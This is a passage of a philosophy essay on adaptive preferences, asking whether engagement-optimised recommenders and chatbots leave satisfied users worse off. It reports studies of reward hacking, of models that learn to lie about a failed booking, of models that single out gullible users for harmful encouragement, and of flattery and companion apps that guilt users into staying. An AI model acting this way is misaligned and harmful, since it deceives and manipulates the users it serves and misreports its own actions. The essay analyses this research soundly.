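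The account also works best for preferences that rest on reasons. The driver wants an efficient car because of her commute, and we can check whether the commute has changed. A love of stonework may not rest on any further reason. Enoch thinks that adapting often means changing a preference for the wrong kind of reason. He concedes that this diagnosis, as he states it, can't be true if preferences are what make things desirable. He takes this as a reason to doubt that they are, though he thinks a revised version of the diagnosis might avoid the problem. A desire theorist will be less willing to give up the assumption, and may say that a basic desire can't be mistaken about its object.

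Irrationality by itself does not amount to harm either. If B and A had been the only two cars, the driver would have ended up with B whether or not she changed her weights, and changing them would have made her happier with it. With C on sale, her mistake overrode her standing desire to spend less on fuel, and so harmed her by 2 points.

### Naming the loss

Anyone who claims that a person with an adaptive preference has been harmed needs to say what the harm is. An objective-list theorist can name a good that she lost, such as health or schooling. A desire theorist can name an unfulfilled desire, whether she had it at the time or would have had it in a better life. Someone who can name neither has so far shown only that the person's options affected what she wants.

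Identifying what a person lost also helps show what would make up for it. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Her parents may have harmed her by depriving her of friendships, or by making her play when she wanted to stop. But taking tennis away from her because of how she came to love it would add another loss.

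## How does optimising a product for engagement change what its users want?

Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a product to increase measured use, such as clicks, time spent, replies or return visits. A company can't force people to spend their evenings with its product the way Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis, but it can run experiments to find out what keeps them there and change the product accordingly.

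### How companies tune a product

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos a person sees. Companies usually tune one roughly like this:

1. They record what each user clicks on, how long she watches and whether she comes back.
2. They train a model to predict from these records how likely she is to click on any given item, or to finish it.
3. The recommender shows her the items with the highest predictions.
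4. When engineers want to change something, they give the new version to a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. If the new version raises the numbers in this A/B test, they keep it.

Because a chatbot writes its replies instead of picking them from a stock, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like a reply, and then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. The reward model usually learns from paid annotators who compare pairs of replies, but it can also learn from customers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the hearts that people can leave on its chatbot's messages. Users leave a heart on about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart, and combined its score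 with scores for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, users left 9.7 per cent more hearts than they did for a chatbot trained without the heart score, and 28 per cent more when the weight on hearts was raised to 0.3.

Most visibly, the chatbot became more positive and bubbly. When the team optimised too hard for hearts, the chatbot also began to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a warm goodbye is a good way to get one. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

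Han and colleagues chose hearts as a proxy for satisfaction, partly because users who left more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. But that may only mean that people who like the chatbot both leave hearts and come back.

Meta's social chatbot team openly aimed to increase engagement with the characters its chatbots play on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had annotators rank replies by how engaging they were. They also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or write again within ten minutes. Because the user data was noisy, they relied mainly on the annotators and used these predictions only to select training examples. They released eight new versions after the public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of them increased both the breadth of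 engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent, and its depth, by up to 19.4 per cent.

A user's reply within ten minutes doesn't show whether she was glad she wrote back, or whether she would have wanted this kind of conversation a year ago. On the comparative account, whether the product harmed her depends on what she would otherwise have done with her evening, which the company's logs don't record.

### Four routes to a satisfied user who is worse off

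The man who chats with a program every evening gives it the highest rating. If he is nevertheless worse off, this could have happened in several ways.

| Route | How it might happen to him | What happens to his wants |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | He gets the answer he needed after twenty messages, when one would have done, and the company takes the twenty as a sign of enthusiasm | They stay the same, but the company is wrong about them |
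| Feeding an impulse | He means to stop at ten o'clock, but every reply ends with a question he can't resist answering | They conflict, and the product serves the one he would rather resist |
| Changing what he wants | After a year of flattery, he no longer wants the frankness he used to value | He acquires wants that the product can satisfy more easily |
| Crowding out | His friends stop calling because he is never free, and in time he stops wanting their company | He comes to want only what is left |

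In crowding out, a person comes to prefer one option because he has lost the others. This makes it the only route that closely matches an adaptive preference. The routes can also combine. A man who stays up late on impulse may see less of his friends and then lose them.

### Chips and salad

Suppose you are at a party and have eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that you love chips and refill the bowl, while you are hoping that he will move it somewhere else. If you had finished a bowl of salad, you would probably be glad of more. The host relies on revealed preferences, meaning what your choices suggest you want, so he can't tell the two cases apart. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms are in the host's position, and that even a platform that only wanted to make its users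 happy could make them worse off.

Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever it has just seen, while system 2 thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The model has four parameters:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could have done with the time instead.
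- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. They call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next one. They call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then she would like to leave, but she carries on until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. So, on average,

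utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The user's System 2 can foresee all this, and she doesn't visit at all if the utility would be negative. The platform observes only how long she stays.

Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, so that she wants five items on average, and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
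|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 (10/11) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Engagement rises down to the fifth row, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the most engaging content always gives the user exactly zero utility. A company that tracked only session length would think its product was improving, and wouldn't understand why its most engaged user then deleted her account.

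The platform can't avoid this by studying session length more closely, because sessions of the same length can benefit her by different amounts. If content with no moreishness held her interest for longer, with q = 0.9, she would look at ten items and gain 20. If q stayed at 0.8 and p rose to 5/6, she would also look at ten items but gain only 5.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because the items that hook people may also be better. If each item's value v increased with its moreishness p, so that v = 3 + p, the user's utility would rise from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 and then fall to zero at about p = 0.94.

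Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. The second kind can make her worse off without tempting her. Suppose she wants to mend a tap. With clear, short videos, v = 5 and q = 0.5, so she watches two on average and gains 8. With a long-winded series, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so she watches five on average and gains 5. A platform that maximises session length will give her the series. She watches every episode willingly and may well be pleased when the tap stops dripping, but she gains 3 less than she would have from the short videos because the platform misread her patience as a preference.

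If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best they could get. A platform can find out whether it is serving chips or salad by asking people how they feel after a session. If they are happier after longer sessions up to a point and less happy beyond it, the content is probably valuable but too moreish, and reminders to take a break might help. In the fourth row, for example, if one item in ten were a reminder with no value and no pull, and the user's span stayed the same, her sessions would shrink from 14 items to about 9 and her utility would rise from 1 to about 4.

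This user is never worse off on average than she would be without the product, because she stays away whenever she expects to lose by visiting. Even at p = 0.9 she gains 1. She loses only in comparison with a less moreish version of the product, which would have given her up to 10. Someone who overestimates her self-control could end up worse off than if she had no product at all.

### Making people easier to satisfy

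Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what the user wants stays the same throughout a session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each of a system's actions, and the system learns to get the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change this state as well as the outside world, so the same action may get a high score from her today and a low one next month.

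On one account, a system influences someone if her cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every best way of pursuing it influences her, even if nobody intends this.

In one of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or stays one, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. We can treat each step as a week. These are the marks he would give:

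| | Show him conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over three weeks, the best policy depends on when we ask for his marks.

| Whose marks count | Show them every week | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's in each week, as he then is | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
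| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |

If the system scores each week by how Bob feels at the time, converting him scores −100 in the first week and 100 in every week afterwards. This gives a lower total than leaving him alone over two weeks (0 instead of 20) but a higher one over three, and every further week widens the gap by 90. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible cognitive states and can't go back once they have changed. If the system can score higher on average after the change than before it, and it plans far enough ahead, it has an incentive to cause the change, however much the person would have hated the idea.

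A system can get higher future ratings from someone by meeting her present standards better or by changing those standards. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied.

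Maximising clicks over the long run comes closest to scoring a recommender by the ratings a person gives at each moment. As Bob's case shows, the recommender can then raise its score by turning him into someone who clicks more. Scoring it only by his final ratings is worse, because this ignores his early objections and rewards changing him even if the system plans only a week ahead. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings is similar, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. A chatbot might therefore learn to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

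Counting only Bob's initial marks protects him as he is now. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the same rule would have kept him one, and drawn him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also lead a person into a life he will hate. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it, although by then he would rate the life −10 at every step.

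Making the system more short-sighted would protect Bob, since converting him brings no net gain within two weeks. But it would encourage clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses users' trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence they think undesirable or makes the system far too cautious. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the user that might result would be at least as happy with its behaviour as with its doing nothing, which rules out any action in Bob's case.

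A second example uses exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want that now, but once she has some energy she will be glad of the nudges and want more. Many people would side with the energetic Diana but not with Bob the conspiracy theorist, and no formula based only on the numbers can support both judgements. As with the would-be lawyer who came to love cutting stone, we need some other basis for deciding which desires count.

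*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change someone's preferences in any direction. It compares how the person's preferences would be expected to develop with the system and under some baseline, and caps both the total difference and the shift in any single step. This would at least slow Bob's conversion. But a limit only on the amount of change would also hold back a good teacher, and somebody has to choose the baseline. For a teenager whose friends all use similar products, it is hard to say what her preferences would have been without those products.

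### Why this is closer to manipulation

Bob can watch everything he could watch before. His new taste for conspiracy theories isn't adaptive in the minimal sense, because no limit on his options explains it. He developed it because the recommender showed him things that would give him the taste, and because having it made him more profitable to serve. More options wouldn't undo this, though they might well revive a desire that someone had lost for lack of options.

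Manipulation in Elster's sense is deliberate, so the word may not perfectly fit a recommender, which may have no intentions. But training acts partly like an intention, since it keeps whatever behaviour raised the score, including behaviour that raised it by changing people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives two ways a language model might become manipulative. It could imitate the manipulative characters in novels and other training text, or developers could reward manipulation by training it to maximise people's approval.

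An engineer who just wants longer sessions also meets Elster's condition for instilling convenient attitudes, since she isn't trying to.

### When the alternatives disappear

Carroll and colleagues also describe a case of crowding out in a cooking game where a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions in the pot, and then someone fetches a plate and serves it. The person starts out caring only about serving, but doing a job makes her like it more. Her liking for onion duty runs from 0 to 1 and moves halfway towards 1 each time she delivers an onion, so three onions raise it from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

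Each soup earns 25 points regardless of who does which job, and the person gets up to one extra point each time she does a job she likes. Someone who loves serving can get 1 extra point per soup, but someone who loves delivering onions can get 3, because each soup takes three onions and only one plate. A robot that maximises her satisfaction from moment to moment therefore has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. Once she prefers that job, the robot can move away and she won't go back to serving. A robot designed to satisfy her initial preferences might instead block the onions, to prevent her from coming to prefer delivering them.

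She formed her new preference because the robot had closed off the other job, so it is adaptive in the minimal sense. It differs from the fox's in that nobody in the fable gained by keeping the grapes out of reach.

The game is a thought experiment, and a chatbot can't stop a man from phoning his friends. He is more likely to lose his alternatives to the chatbot by neglecting them. A year after he starts using it, his friends may have stopped inviting him out. If he then stops caring whether they invite him, his indifference is an adaptive preference, even though his taste for the chatbot isn't.

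A product can also crowd out alternatives for people who hardly use it. If enough members of a chess club stay at home and play online, the club closes for everyone. An A/B test would miss this, because both groups of users have lost the club.

### Training chatbots on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to get a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all the situations they tried. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved badly in all of them.

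In one case, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed where she couldn't see it. The model learned to tell her that the booking had gone through, and she approved because she didn't know it had failed. In another, users talked about wanting to steal or take drugs and gave better ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

The experiment came closest to changing what people want with users who were undecided, for instance about whether to try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead. But this may have changed only what they believed about smoking. Williams and colleagues had also designed the experiment so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic.

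They then made only some of the users gullible. Even when just 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. The model trained with so few gullible users did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice).

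Adding conventional safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking case the model being trained stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

All the users were simulated, so the model could exploit only the weaknesses that the researchers had given them. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the team tried as many as ten. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model whom to exploit and how. But both the experiment and Meta's A/B tests, which counted hearts and measured engagement, provide very little evidence about lasting changes in what people want.

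*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) suggests predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several periods, instead of a single reaction such as a heart. If a chatbot began getting hearts by saying goodbye, developers might see hearts rise while another user behaviour got worse, and could give each behaviour a positive or negative weight in the next round of training. They can do this only for behaviour they record, and chatbot logs don't usually show whether users had dinner with friends.

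## What have studies found about users who are satisfied and worse off?

Researchers can learn what is missing from a company's logs by asking people about the rest of their lives. They can also randomly assign people to different versions of a product, as companies do in A/B tests. Suppose they did this with men like the one who talks to a chatbot every evening, and concluded that he was worse off. They might mean that he regrets those evenings or will regret them one day, that he has become lonelier without noticing, or that he has lost friends whose company he no longer values. He could hardly dispute that he has regrets, but he might not agree that losing those friends made him worse off.

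### Tweets people would rather not see

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The researchers showed each person both sets in random order and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

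Users said that 62 per cent of the political tweets Twitter picked expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological set. Twitter's picks made people angrier and lowered their opinion of their political opponents. People also wanted Twitter's political picks less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. A gap of that size means that the average answer for the chronological tweets was higher than roughly 57 per cent of the answers for Twitter's picks.

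But across all the tweets, people slightly preferred Twitter's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. So the ranking served them worse than a simple list only on politics, and the evidence for that is what they said immediately after reading. They resemble the party guest who keeps eating chips but would like the host to take the bowl away, and nothing in the experiment suggests that their desires had changed.

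The researchers then rearranged the same tweets, putting the ones each person wanted to see at the top. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They had fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the reader's opponents. Someone who thinks people benefit from hearing from those they disagree with could say that this timeline harmed its readers too, even though it gave them what they asked for, but many readers would reject that standard.

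The experiment measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the anger lasts. In a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found that the rankings had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents in general over periods of up to three months.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, may be a clearer example of a product working against what its user has just said she wants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six such apps. When a user said goodbye, five of them tried to keep her there by, for example, making her feel guilty, hinting that she would miss something, or describing the character as physically holding her back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. A user who stays for another half an hour seems more likely to have lost self-control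 because of the app than to have changed her mind.

### Are users lonelier?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly gave each person a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

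By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the results don't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year might explain both.

The differences between versions were tiny. People who talked about personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. People who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The estimated effects on loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. These estimates also adjust for how long people talked, so they would miss any harm that the voices caused by keeping people talking longer. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

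The heaviest users' results most resemble the case of the man with the chatbot. People who talked for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started out. But participants chose how much longer than five minutes to talk, so the extra use may not have caused the loneliness. For example, someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. The trial also provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings talking to a chatbot, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

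Here, the claim that users are worse off rests on changes in questionnaire scores. A participant could have lost half a point on the social contact scale without noticing, or noticed less contact and not blamed the chatbot. The dependence scale comes closest to measuring desire, because it covers distress at separation from the chatbot and the need for it. The average score after the first week was 1.45 out of 5, so most people had hardly any such need.

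However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is a good reason not to treat every return visit as a sign of addiction, though it doesn't show that companions are harmless.

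AI companions may also make people less lonely, at least for a while. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the effects of long-term AI use. The review is mostly a warning, but it cites evidence that companions relieve loneliness and isolation, and can improve the long-term well-being of people who already have a moderate number of social ties. It also cites evidence of dependency and withdrawal. The same product could plausibly relieve one person's loneliness and give another a reason to stay at home.

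### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested whether a chatbot that acts like a friend could separate wanting from liking in the same way.

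To vary how friendly their chatbot was, the researchers identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that made it joke, claim feelings, confide in users and take an interest in them. By adding or subtracting this pattern while the model was writing, they made five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to extremely warm (+1). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

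The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points out of 100.

| What people reported | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | +0.2 (no significant difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

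The warm versions lost most of their extra appeal within a month, partly because people tired of them and partly because people grew to like the cold ones. People's sadness about ending their conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign of wanting. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations and could naturally have started to feel sad about it.

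Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About a quarter would have done so if both scores had moved up or down at random, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. The team estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

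The last row of the table is some of the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change what people want. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a warm version or a different one, and adjusted for the same intention as reported before the trial. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a warm version made no significant difference to their intentions a month later. Repeated use therefore seems necessary to produce the desire. The change was modest, though, and people may not have acted on the intention they reported.

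What these people lost is less clear. The warm versions improved their mood after each conversation, though by less as the month went on, and had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who had discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics. But they were doing about as well as people who had talked to a chatbot only once, while those who had discussed politics were doing better. Participants were not randomly assigned to the different trials, so the comparison with single conversations is weaker. If it holds, discussing personal matters with the chatbot left people worse off than discussing politics would have, but no worse off than hardly using it.

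The effects were strongest at a warmth of about +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth of about +0.28, so the products people already use are fairly close to the most appealing level. Their own chatbot ran on a much smaller model than the leading companies use.

### Advice that takes your side

People often ask chatbots for advice about their quarrels, and a sycophantic chatbot tends to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For every post, other Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases.

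In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side were about 1 point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In 2026 Cheng, Lee and colleagues published a version of the paper in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that people whose chatbot took their side were less willing to repair their relationships.

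These users were satisfied, but they were worse off only if they should have made amends. In an experiment with invented disputes, Cheng and colleagues could cite the Reddit users' verdict that the person was wrong. In the experiment with real conflicts, they had only the participant's side of the story, and they had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases. Some participants may have been in the right, and the less flattering chatbot may have made them willing to give apologies they didn't owe. Every participant in this experiment discussed the conflict with a chatbot, so we can't tell which chatbot moved people further from what they would have concluded alone. We also don't know who apologised, because participants reported only what they were willing to do.

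The flattery seems to have changed people's beliefs more than their desires. A man who becomes convinced that his sister started the argument may still want to treat her fairly, but he no longer thinks that fairness requires an apology. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, so he might want to apologise after all if he heard his sister's side.

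Telling a user that a chatbot is flattering him may not stop it from influencing him. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers had people discuss a personal issue with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Warning labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

### Friends who suffer by comparison

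Measuring what flattery does to a friendship over time takes more than a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. Another group had no chatbot.

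People normally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared to 5.70. However, they spent as much time with other people and felt just as well understood by them. Their mood was no different, and they were no less humble about their own opinions.

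Participants who used the flattering chatbot saw their friends as often as before but rated the experience slightly lower. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group rated people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on how well they felt understood. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing was statistically associated with the drop in social satisfaction. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the researchers did not assign the gap at random.

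If the standard did rise, the lower score is ambiguous in the same way as the servant's two scores out of ten. People may enjoy their friends less, or they may enjoy them as much as before but rate them more strictly. Either way, the evidence of harm comes from the users themselves, though they may not have connected their dissatisfaction with the chatbot. The difference is also small, about 0.2 standard deviations. People were less satisfied than they would have been with a neutral chatbot, but this doesn't show that they would have been better off with no chatbot.

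The change in whom people turn to for advice looks more like a change in desire. But it appeared early in the trial and then stayed about the same, as it might if people had simply discovered that the chatbot was easy to talk to. To tell learning from habit, Elster would take the chatbot away for a while and see whether the old preference came back, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't do this.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose which to go on talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known what they were getting and to have wanted to feel understood more than they wanted good advice, at least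 after a few minutes.

### Thumbs up, and regret

In experiments, researchers decide what the chatbot is like and what people discuss, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers checked Claude's classifications against human ones, then had Claude sort and summarise the conversations to protect users' privacy.

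The researchers looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really hers, or acting against her own values. Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had serious potential to distort the user's view of reality, typically because Claude confirmed something she already suspected. Milder cases were more common in some areas, and about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems.

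Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for one of these problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern changed when there were signs that something had actually gone wrong.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
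|---|---|
| The user seems to have adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user acted against her own values | Much lower |
| The user made a value judgement that wasn't hers | Much lower |

In some of the conversations about actions, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. Some said, "It wasn't me." The harm claim is strongest here because it rests on the users' own regret, but these users weren't satisfied. The low ratings are also partly due to the method, since Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases.

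The users who adopted false beliefs were satisfied. Some became convinced that the police were watching them or that dead people were alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most of them went on believing. The claim that they were worse off depends on facts they would deny. A desire theorist can still accept it without overruling any of their wishes, because a man who leaves his wife over an imaginary conspiracy presumably didn't want to leave her without a real reason.

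A change in what people value would be the hardest problem to detect in this way. In the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no clear instance of a user who had made a value judgement that wasn't her own. They warn against concluding that there were none, since they could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted Claude's view of her mother would see no problem to report. The servant presents the same difficulty, and studying more conversations of the same kind won't remove it.

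The ratings are also limited because only some users leave them, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A high rating also doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations, in which the user was inviting Claude to take over, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the replies this model scored highest didn't make the problem much better or worse.

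### Skills that fade

A person who relies on AI for her work may lose an ability and remain just as satisfied. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues of cancer specialists who used AI. The specialists became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Ehsan and colleagues call harms of this kind "asymptomatic". The specialists need their expertise to check the AI's output, so as they lose it, they become less likely to notice the AI's errors or their own decline.

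According to Denton and colleagues, a student who uses AI to get past a gap in her knowledge can feel competent without understanding the material. They also report early evidence that AI can support learning over time when teachers or designers plan its use carefully.

In these cases, the evidence that someone is worse off is a measured loss that she may not have noticed, and her desires may not have changed. The specialist presumably still wants to be good at diagnosing cancer and would be dismayed to learn that she is getting worse at it. But some lost skills may not matter to the person who loses them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS. If she never cared about navigating that way and always gets where she is going, it is hard to see what she should regret.

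## Do the accounts of well-being count these users as harmed?

Rosa means to stop watching short videos at half past ten, but she watches until midnight and regrets it in the morning. Karl asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his daughter. The chatbot takes his side, so he gives it a high rating and doesn't apologise. His daughter stops confiding in him, and he never finds out. Lena has used an AI system to draft her local newspaper column for three years, and she no longer wants to write without help. Walter has seen hardly anyone since the council cut the bus to his club. He talks to an AI companion instead and has come to prefer it to human company. He has thought about this preference and is glad to have it.

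These users are invented, but each has something in common with people in the studies. To find out whether a product harmed them, we can score their lives by the simple desire account, the informed-desire account, an objective list, or what I'll call the autonomy account. The last is based on Colburn's view that satisfying a want improves a person's life only if the want is her own.

### Rosa and Karl

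Suppose engineers changed Rosa's video feed last month. She used to watch ten videos and go to bed, and now she watches sixty. Each video satisfies a desire of strength 0.1, and she wants to be rested the next day at strength 6. A night with the old feed scored 1 + 6 = 7, and a night with the new one, which leaves her tired, scores 6 − 6 = 0, so on the simple desire account the change harmed her by 7. But if the new feed also made each urge three times as strong, she would score 18 − 6 = 12, and the same account would imply that the change benefited her. Parfit raised this problem on a larger scale with his example of an addict. A desire theorist can avoid it by counting only what Rosa finds truly appealing, as Heathwood does, and that may not include many of the later videos.

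It is easier to show that Rosa is harmed on the other accounts. She knows the late nights are bad for her, and when she thinks clearly she wants to stop. Her urge to go on conflicts with what she cares about, so it is hardly her own. She also loses sleep, which affects her health, and most objective lists include health. None of this implies that she would be better off without the app, since a feed that made it easy to stop at half past ten might suit her very well.

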